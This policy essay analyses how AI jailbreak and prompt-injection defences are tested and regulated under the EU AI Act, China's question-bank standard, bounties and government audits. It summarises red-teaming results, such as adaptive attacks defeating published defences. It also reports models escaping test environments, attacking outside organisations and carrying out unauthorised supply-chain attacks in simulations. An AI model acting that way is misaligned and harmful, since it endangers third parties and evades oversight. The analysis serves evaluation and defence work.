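The AI Office learns about the tests mainly from the developer's Model Report. In it, the developer must justify its decision that the risk is acceptable and say when that justification would fail. The developer must give all the test results relevant to the risk, explain how testers ran and scored each test, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to what the model could do at full capability. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and how much time and access testers had. Finally, it must attach any available reports by the outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, or why there were none.

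This would tell a reader far more than a statement that the model passed a red-team test. The developer also has to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the testers asked and how the model replied.

Five random examples are enough to reveal an obviously flawed test but not an occasional error. Suppose the grading software recorded 2% of the answers as refusals when they were harmful. The chance that five random examples include none of the misgraded answers is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, officials would need 149 examples. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should whenever a developer's case depends on a very low failure rate.

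The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. People could therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results. The Office doesn't have to approve the report.

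Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for releasing the model, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they normally send an updated report at least every six months.

### What the AI Office can do

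Under Article 91, the AI Office can request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so if the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or "to investigate systemic risks", according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. This power remains in the AI Act as amended in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

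Under the article, the Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from its scientific panel, which implies that it can also do so without one. It could probably select a few models each year and have skilled attackers try to break their safeguards. If a developer objected that routine testing is not an investigation, the Office could reasonably reply that it can hardly investigate the risk of misuse without finding out whether the safeguards work.

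The practical rules for such tests came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects experts. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft included access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and to the computers that host the model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* adds that the draft allowed safeguards for the integrity of the evaluation. These safeguards matter because a developer that could watch the attacks live might block them one by one, and the testers would then measure its staff's reactions instead of the model's defences.

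If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce the risk, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a developer for breaching its duties or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €60 billion could be fined up to €1.8 billion. After a successful jailbreak, the Commission would still have to show that the developer had tested the model inadequately or done too little about the risk, because the jailbreak would not in itself be a breach.

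### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

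The requests followed several incidents in which models broke into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

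The Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes, excludes models used for research or development before release, and some lawyers argue that this puts the tests outside the Act. But Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have little power over a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model, even though such experiments can already harm outsiders.

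Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This indicates that the AI Office had not tested either company's models under Article 92 in connection with the incidents. There is also no public report of such a test on another developer's model. The Office may have tried models informally, since anyone can open an account.

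The requests mainly show whether developers can describe their procedures. The inquiry into the incidents may reveal more, because investigators can compare those descriptions with what happened. But it mainly concerns whether the companies contained their own tests, and a company could do that and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

The Commission regards testing by the AI Office as a fallback. It describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when discussions are insufficient. Discussions can be productive because a developer may admit a weakness more readily in a meeting than in a legal proceeding, but their results are hard for outsiders to judge.

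According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff in late July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A small staff limits testing but doesn't rule it out. If six people spent 20 working days attacking a model, the test would take 120 person-days, and ten such tests would take about 15% of the roughly 7,900 person-days that 36 people work in a year. Finding six people who are good at attacking models may be harder than finding the time. The Office can draw on outside experts, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a scientific panel of 60 and a new adviser whose work includes model testing.

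### Comparison with Regulation No. 155

The AI rules generally require more of the developer's tests than the vehicle rules require of the manufacturer's tests, but they require less of the authority than the vehicle rules do. The table includes the Code, which is voluntary.

| Step | Regulation No. 155 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the company | The authority certifies the maker's security management for up to three years | The developer reviews its own safety framework at least yearly and sends it to the AI Office |
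| Company's own tests | The maker does "appropriate and sufficient" testing (paragraph 7.3.6) | The developer does adversarial testing that reflects the state of the art (Article 55) |
| Outside testers | No requirement | The Code requires them before release, with two exceptions |
| Authority's document check | The authority must check the file before approval (paragraph 5.1.1) | The AI Office receives a report, sometimes after release, and need not approve it |
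| Authority's own test | The authority or its technical service must test a vehicle (paragraph 5.1.2) | The AI Office may evaluate a model (Article 92) |
| Decision to sell | The authority can refuse approval | The developer decides, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
| After release | The maker reports at least once a year | The developer normally updates its report every six months for its most capable models and gives outsiders access |

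Article 55 improves on the vehicle rules most importantly by making attacks a compulsory part of testing. Because the Code names jailbreaks, a model developer can't plausibly treat them as outside its duty to test, whereas a car maker can argue that altered road signs are not a cyber threat. Outside evaluators under the Code also get time and access that Regulation No. 155 does not require anyone to give a penetration tester.

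The vehicle rules require more of the authority before sale, because the AI Office doesn't have to examine a model before its release. A software error could switch off a model's filter for some customers, and the developer could release the model without anyone outside the company having to check. A simple installation check would catch this error and take much less skill than a jailbreak.

If the AI Office chooses to test a model, though, it can go further than a vehicle authority usually does. Article 92 allows it to investigate the risk itself, whereas paragraph 5.1.2 directs the technical service to the measures in the maker's file. A vehicle authority has to carry out its weaker test on every type it approves, while the AI Office has so far not used its power. If the AI Office used it regularly, the AI rules would produce better evidence of robustness than the vehicle rules do.

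### Why leave the tests to developers?

The developer knows its model best. Its engineers know what data they trained it on, which safeguards they added in a hurry and which attacks worked last time. An outside team might spend half of its 20 days learning this. The developer can also start testing while it is still training the model, when problems are easier to fix.

Developers also release models much faster than an authority could approve them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by the end of the year. If approval took as long as the RDW's process for Tesla's driving system, most customers would have stopped using a model by the time the authority decided.

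Secrecy is another reason to limit the number of testers. A working jailbreak is useful to criminals, and a detailed test of a model's knowledge of pathogens may contain dangerous information. Each additional organisation with access to a model's weights also increases the risk that someone will steal them.

Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU says its present law is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines or even bans. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found legal experts questioning how far the AI Office's powers extend after the summer's incidents.

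The arguments for developer-led testing are good reasons to require developers to test, but weaker reasons for letting only developers attack the safeguards. An outside team can use the developer's knowledge if it receives the earlier test results. Fast releases make prior approval impractical, but the AI Office could still attack a sample of models after release, much as European authorities now test samples of cars already on the market. The need for secrecy justifies vetting the testers and withholding the details of successful attacks, but it doesn't rule out testing by the AI Office, which has a legal duty of confidentiality.

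The main weakness of a developer-led duty is that the company has an interest in the result, since finding a serious jailbreak just before launch may delay the product. Most developers probably want to find such flaws, because a public failure would embarrass them and might harm people. But the company's own staff decide how many weeks of testing are enough while the company is waiting to sell the model.

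The requirement for state-of-the-art testing is supposed to counter this incentive by making a weak test unlawful. The AI Office can enforce this only if it can recognise a weak test. Suppose two developers each report that 20 days of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. One hired excellent attackers and has a robust model, while the other hired mediocre ones and has a fragile model. Their reports may describe the same methods and hours. The Office could examine the attackers' qualifications and read some of their attempts, but the surest way to tell the models apart would be to have better attackers try to break both.

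## Fixed test lists and attackers who adapt

A law could prescribe the test itself, including the questions, the sample and the pass mark. Officials then wouldn't have to judge whether a developer's attackers were any good, and anyone could check the arithmetic. China has come close to this for generative AI. Its rules rely on fixed test lists, which are sets of questions or attacks that the tester chooses beforehand and doesn't change in response to the system.

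### China's question banks

Companies have to file with the authorities in China if their AI services could influence public opinion there. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the country's technical committee on cyber security standards, says they should assess the service before filing and include the assessment report when they file. According to SESEC, the document sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI.

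A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025 with much the same numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). They class it as "recommended", but according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
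|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The largest bank covers 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, leaked trade secrets and invasions of privacy. It must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. People check the answers to one sample of 1,000 questions, and software checks the answers to another. The company must update all the banks at least once a month.

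The 5% ceiling on refusals is a good idea because without it a company could pass the refusal test with a model that refuses everything.

Under the 2024 document, the company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. A company that falls short on some points can explain why and describe its plans, and the report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements.

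The company also writes the questions. The standard sets how many there must be and what they must cover, but not their wording. Two companies that each report 93% have therefore been tested on different questions, which removes one of the main advantages of a fixed list. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then retest them. Its rules on question banks don't prohibit a company from training on the questions it will later use for the assessment.

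An overall pass mark can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank are on the promotion of terrorism. A model that answers all 50 unsafely but nearly all the others safely still scores about 97.5%. In the refusal bank, a subject with 20 of the 500 questions makes up only 4% of the score, so a model that never refused on that subject would usually still pass.

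The standard addresses attackers by requiring companies to monitor what users type for "malicious input attacks", but it suggests assessing this by reviewing the company's documentation and logs, much as under Regulation No. 155. CSET, which translated the standard, chose "safety" for a Chinese word that can also mean "security" because the text mainly concerns accidents rather than deliberate abuse. A high score is reasonable evidence that a service gives ordinary users acceptable answers, but much weaker evidence for a robustness claim.

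### The statistics of failed attacks

Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a large pool and all of them fail. If a share *p* of the pool would succeed, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the attacks in the pool work. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*.

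A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. With 200 independent tries from the same pool, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To be 95% confident that such an attacker had less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need to see about 11,700 failed attacks in a row. China's refusal test allows the model to answer 5% of the questions it should refuse. At that rate, an attacker with 60 independent tries would succeed about 95% of the time.

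A company can make repeated attempts harder. TC260's 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. An attacker who stopped at four a day would need 50 days to make 200 attempts from one account, but only one day with 50 accounts. The 2025 standard lets the company set the exact limits. These limits are a safeguard, but they work only if the company's software detects the attempts.

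The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If all 300 attacks are rewordings of one idea, they will probably fail together, so the tester learns little more from them than from one.

It also applies only to the pool the tester drew from. If the warehouse inspector tries 300 keys taken at random from a locksmith's box and none opens the door, the inspector can conclude that few keys in the box fit the lock, but not whether a crowbar would open the door. An adaptive attacker is not limited to the box and can also learn from each failure, so the 200th attempt may be much better than the first.

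### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. For most of them, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

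| Kind of defence | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: about 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden checks that attackers are not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

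MetaSecAlign, a model made by further training Llama 3.3 70B, resisted a public benchmark's fixed attacks much better than it resisted adaptive ones. The fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it. In a direct comparison, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 35% of the time against Llama and 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Those figures alone would suggest that the extra training had removed most of the weakness, but adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Llama and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

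The results are even starker for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers tested without any added defence and with seven different ones. The standard attack never succeeded in the eight set-ups, but an automated attacker allowed up to 800 queries succeeded in 47% to 81% of the scenarios, depending on the set-up. Successful attacks typically needed 38 to 110 queries.

The comparison somewhat understates how well fixed lists can perform, because the benchmark's standard attack was a single template that had been public for some time. A longer list of newer attacks would have done better. The researchers also chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and when they attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have.

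However, people with less information did at least as well. The researchers held a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants did not know which challenges had a defence, but they beat all 40. The automated attacker faced 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

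Most entries in the contest failed. With one defence in place, only 0.2% of submissions against a version of GPT-5 Mini succeeded. The average is a poor measure of harm because it depends heavily on how many beginners took part. A report that gave only the average would make this result look excellent while leaving out what the harm depends on, which is what the best attackers find and whether they share it.

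### Public contests and bounties

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get AI agents to break their rules, for instance by leaking private data or making forbidden purchases. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and the prize pool was $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Participants repeatedly succeeded against every model on every kind of behaviour the organisers tested.

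Success depended strongly on the kind of attack. Attackers who typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. A tester who sampled only direct attacks would have found a success rate about a fifth of that for planted instructions, however large the sample.

The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, which is a fixed list. One attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models. The benchmark also worked against two models that were not in the contest. A fixed list can therefore be a very hard test while its attacks are new. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark private and update it through further contests.

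The results of a newer contest appeared in March 2026. This time the attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) says that the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

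Anthropic's tests of its classifiers in 2024 and 2025 had more varied results. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a bounty for which the company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for each report. The bounty lasted two months, according to Anthropic's web page on *Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

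The participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000, but none found a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. When the researchers required full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports.

That was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a product anyone could have sold. China's 5% ceiling on refusals applies to a different set of questions, but the prototype would very probably have exceeded it.

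One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had worked, but a software error in its installation had let some flagged text through. Attackers found the fault without being told to inspect the installation, because they were looking for any way in.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public trial with eight levels and rewards of up to $20,000, according to *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an online summary, reports 339 active participants. Four of them eventually passed every level, and one had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

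The public trial took fewer hours than the bounty by these estimates, and it found a universal jailbreak. This does not show that the bounty was badly run, because the tasks were different and by the time of the trial Anthropic had developed a version of the classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests.

### Four systems and one bounty programme

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued this work on four successive systems. The oldest used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Its replacement read the two together, and the two later systems reduced computation by sending only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive classifier. The attackers now had eight target questions. A break counted as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

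| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last-generation system had the same basic design as the first bounty's system, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This time attackers found four, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic had made the safeguard far more usable without an obvious loss of robustness.

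It is less certain whether the production version is harder to break than the oldest one. At the oldest system's rate of 1.9 breaks per 100,000 attempts, we would expect 3.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The improvement may well be real, but breaks are so rare that luck could also explain it, even with 198,000 attempts.

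The two-stage cascade better illustrates how a clean result can miss weaknesses. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants were free to adapt and had money to gain, so the experts probably had more skill, better tools or more patience.

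Sharma and colleagues also point out that bounty participants received their money once they got answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful jailbreak. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited Anthropic's grading method and probably contained less useful information than their scores suggested. Someone with a jailbreak that works on a commercial product may also keep it if it is worth more to them than the reward.

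### What fixed lists are good for

Fixed lists are still useful for comparing designs. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks. This let them discard weak designs cheaply. They then paid people to attack the final system, because they could not predict from a good score on old attacks how it would cope with new ones.

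A fixed list is also the obvious way to check that an update hasn't broken anything. A developer may change its model or filters many times a year and can't hire expert attackers each time, but it can run 2,000 old attacks overnight. If the previous version blocked 1,990 of them and the new one blocks 1,200, something has gone wrong, perhaps because someone forgot to switch on a filter. China's standard requires companies to reassess their services after important updates, and such a reassessment should find this kind of fault.

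The third use of a fixed list is as a minimum standard. A model that fails against attacks published a year ago is not robust, and showing this doesn't take a month of expert work. Many people who misuse models will copy an attack they found online, so blocking known attacks prevents some harm. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly describes filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, although it reports breaking every filter it tested.

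A safeguard may score well on a fixed test list because it is strong, because the list is old, or because the developer trained on the list, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

A regulator that wanted a useful test list would therefore have to write it, keep it secret and replace it often. It could still publish each list after retiring it, so that researchers could judge it and developers could add it to their routine checks.

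### Can an adaptive test be standardised?

The main objection to adaptive tests is that the law should treat companies alike. If one team breaks a model on the third day and another team still hasn't broken it after a month, the result seems to depend on the team. A developer whose model failed could complain that its competitor had faced weaker attackers. A fixed list of 300 questions may be a poor test, but it is the same for every developer and anyone can repeat it.

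This complaint is partly mistaken. A developer can't fail an adaptive test through bad luck alone, because a successful attack can be repeated and checked. Luck can still produce undeserved passes, which are a real problem, but a regulator can reduce it by keeping everything about the test the same except the attacks.

A red-teaming requirement can start by defining the target. In its bounties, Anthropic set the questions and how much detail an answer needed to count as a success, and let the attackers choose their methods. Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments after the first two systems, so those changes may explain some of the difference between the systems.

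The attackers' access is also easy to specify, and it made a measurable difference in the attacks on MELON, so a test report that omits it is hard to interpret. Since details of a defence tend to leak, a regulator should probably give testers the fuller information.

The budget should cover hours, computing power and the number of attempts. Adding attempts to a single run does not always help. The automated attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make 800 queries but usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. Its results also varied a good deal from run to run, so several separate runs might have found more attacks than a single long run.

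The attackers' skill is the hardest test condition to standardize. Degrees and years of experience are poor substitutes for a record of breaking systems. It would be better to have each team first attack an older system with known weaknesses. The last-generation classifiers would do, since bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in them, taking an average of 27 hours per jailbreak. If a team couldn't break that system in 100 hours, its failure to break the newest one would be weak evidence of robustness. Developers would have to keep some old systems running, which seems a small burden.

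The stopping rule has to be set before the test starts. Anthropic's public trial went five days without anyone passing all the levels. If the company had planned a five-day trial, it could truthfully have announced that hundreds of people had failed. A rule might require the team to continue for 20 working days or until it finds a universal jailbreak, whichever comes first, and forbid the developer from ending the test early.

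Some adaptive attacks can be repeated exactly, or nearly so. An automated attacker is a program, so two laboratories can run the same one with the same budget against different models. It adapts to each model, which a fixed list can't do. But developers could learn to defeat that particular program, and *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against making defense against such attacks the goal. Automated attacks would make a good minimum requirement, with human teams going further.

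Testers can measure the remaining variation between teams. Suppose a share *q* of all qualified teams would break the model under the agreed conditions. If *k* randomly chosen teams all fail to break it, the tester can be 95% confident that *q* is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), by the same reasoning as for the 300 attacks. This limit is 63% for three teams and 26% for ten.

These limits are much weaker than the 1% from 300 failed attacks, but they apply to a more useful quantity. The 1% is an upper limit on the share of attacks in a particular pool that work, whereas *q* is the chance that a skilled team with a known budget succeeds. It would take 59 failed teams to bring the limit for *q* down to 5%, and there may not be that many qualified teams in the world. A regulator can't reach near certainty by hiring more teams, and it should be suspicious of a developer that claims near certainty because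 a very large number of attempts failed.

Such tests are limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by prize money. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, and the prize pool for the 2025 contest on agents was less than twice that, although neither figure includes the cost of the staff who ran them. This shortage is a reason to save skilled people for the most capable models and for major changes, and to use fixed lists for everything else.

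The resulting rule could be as definite as China's requirement that a model refuse at least 95% of 300 questions. It could require, for example, that three qualified teams with full knowledge of the safeguards all fail to find a universal jailbreak in 20 working days. The AI Act's "standardised protocols" could take this form, because a protocol can specify who attacks, for how long and with what access without listing the attacks.

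## Tests of AI models by governments and outside auditors

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so all of them would have failed a pass/fail test. AISI also measures how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards, which varies from minutes to hours.

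AISI gets access to models by agreement with developers, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it. AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids. The jailbreaks they have found produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

In one comparison, AISI's experts tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. The older system took ten minutes to break because the tester only had to find and apply a published weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours because the tester had to invent a universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

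The ten-minute result came from a known weakness that remained in a product. The developer could have found it by running a list of published attacks. AISI also reports that some very recent systems still fall to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

Protection varies by subject as well as by developer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer could truthfully announce that government experts needed five hours to break its model, even though they would have needed only ten minutes for another kind of request. Test reports therefore have to specify the kind of request tested.

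More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Using results from the 2025 contest on AI agents, AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The developer's effort on defences mattered most. This is encouraging for regulators, since a rule can influence how much a company spends on safeguards.

### What changed after the tests

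AISI says it has worked with developers to improve their defences after breaking them. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. The same month, OpenAI reported that the American government's testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining these flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

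The ChatGPT Agent case shows why testers need to be free to follow up on what they find. Each of the two flaws looked harmless on its own because other security measures blocked it. A tester working through a checklist would probably have recorded them as minor without investigating further.

An outside test can also correct the impression that a developer's own results give. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had never exceeded its authorised scope. The scenarios differed, so both results may be right, but someone who saw only OpenAI's figure might have concluded that Astra was better behaved in every respect. These tests examine how a model acts on its own, not whether it resists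 jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to both.

### Hours of effort and pass marks

If AISI had stopped each biological-misuse test after five hours, the older system would have failed and the newer one would have passed. Both would have failed with a ten-hour limit, and both would have passed with a five-minute limit. A "pass" means almost nothing unless the reader knows the time limit, and even then it doesn't show how much longer the system would have lasted.

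Measuring how long it takes to break a system's safeguards helps show which attackers could do it. Anyone curious could spend ten minutes trying, while seven hours of expert work would put off most people but not a determined group. Measuring time also makes it possible to detect changes that a pass/fail test would miss. If an update cuts the time from seven hours to one, the developer has a problem, even though the system would fail the test both before and after the update.

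A single measurement is still very rough. Suppose that an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in every hour of work, and that the average time needed is *m* hours. The chance that a search takes longer than *t* hours is then

*e*^(−*t*/*m*).

About 10% of searches would take more than seven hours if *m* were only 3, and about 10% would take less than seven if *m* were 70. One seven-hour search is therefore compatible with a system that typically takes an expert an afternoon to break and with one that typically takes nearly two working weeks. The British government's public announcement of the report describes the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. It would be safer to conclude only that the newer of the two systems was considerably harder to break. Its attacker had to invent a method, whereas a published one had worked on the other system, and this is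 probably better evidence of the difference than the ratio is.

Estimates in hours of effort measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but using one that somebody else has found may take seconds. These estimates also go out of date as attackers automate their work. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, for example, describes an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate in money can cover both human and automated attacks, since an attacker has to pay for either.

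### Tests without the developer's help

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100, which implies that the weakest model could be jailbroken for about $140 or less.

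FAR.AI used another AI model to generate the attacks, so skilled people might have broken the two stronger models for less. The result is still more useful than a report of two passes and two fails, because a company choosing a model for its customers can see which two an attacker could break for less than the price of a phone, and that the other two have only withstood attacks made on a limited budget.

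The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested AI products. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO picked the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, building an explosive device or attacking the electricity grid. The spring 2026 tests took less than 12 hours per platform. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, including targets, timing and methods. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, confirm that the investigators bypassed the safeguards.

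Because the tests were covert, the companies could not prepare for them, just as Volkswagen could not prepare the cars that researchers rented. But GAO labelled the results A to D without naming the platforms. The finding that all four failed holds without the names, but customers cannot tell how badly each one failed. Even with the names, the results would be a poor basis for ranking the platforms, because each faced only one scenario.

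GAO's success against ChatGPT and Claude is compatible with FAR.AI's results, because their tests differed. GAO did its tests before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out. It also asked about explosives and physical attacks on the grid, while FAR.AI asked about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and developers don't protect all subjects equally. Finally, GAO needed only one feasible plan per platform, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a jailbreak that worked reliably, so a model can meet FAR.AI's standard and fail GAO's.

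### Testing by the American government

The American government also tests models with the developers' cooperation, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now written CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

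The agreements with these three companies cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing such models is the best way to find out what they could do for someone who got past their safeguards, but it doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to get past. The record of a month of government testing may therefore contain no evidence for a robustness claim.

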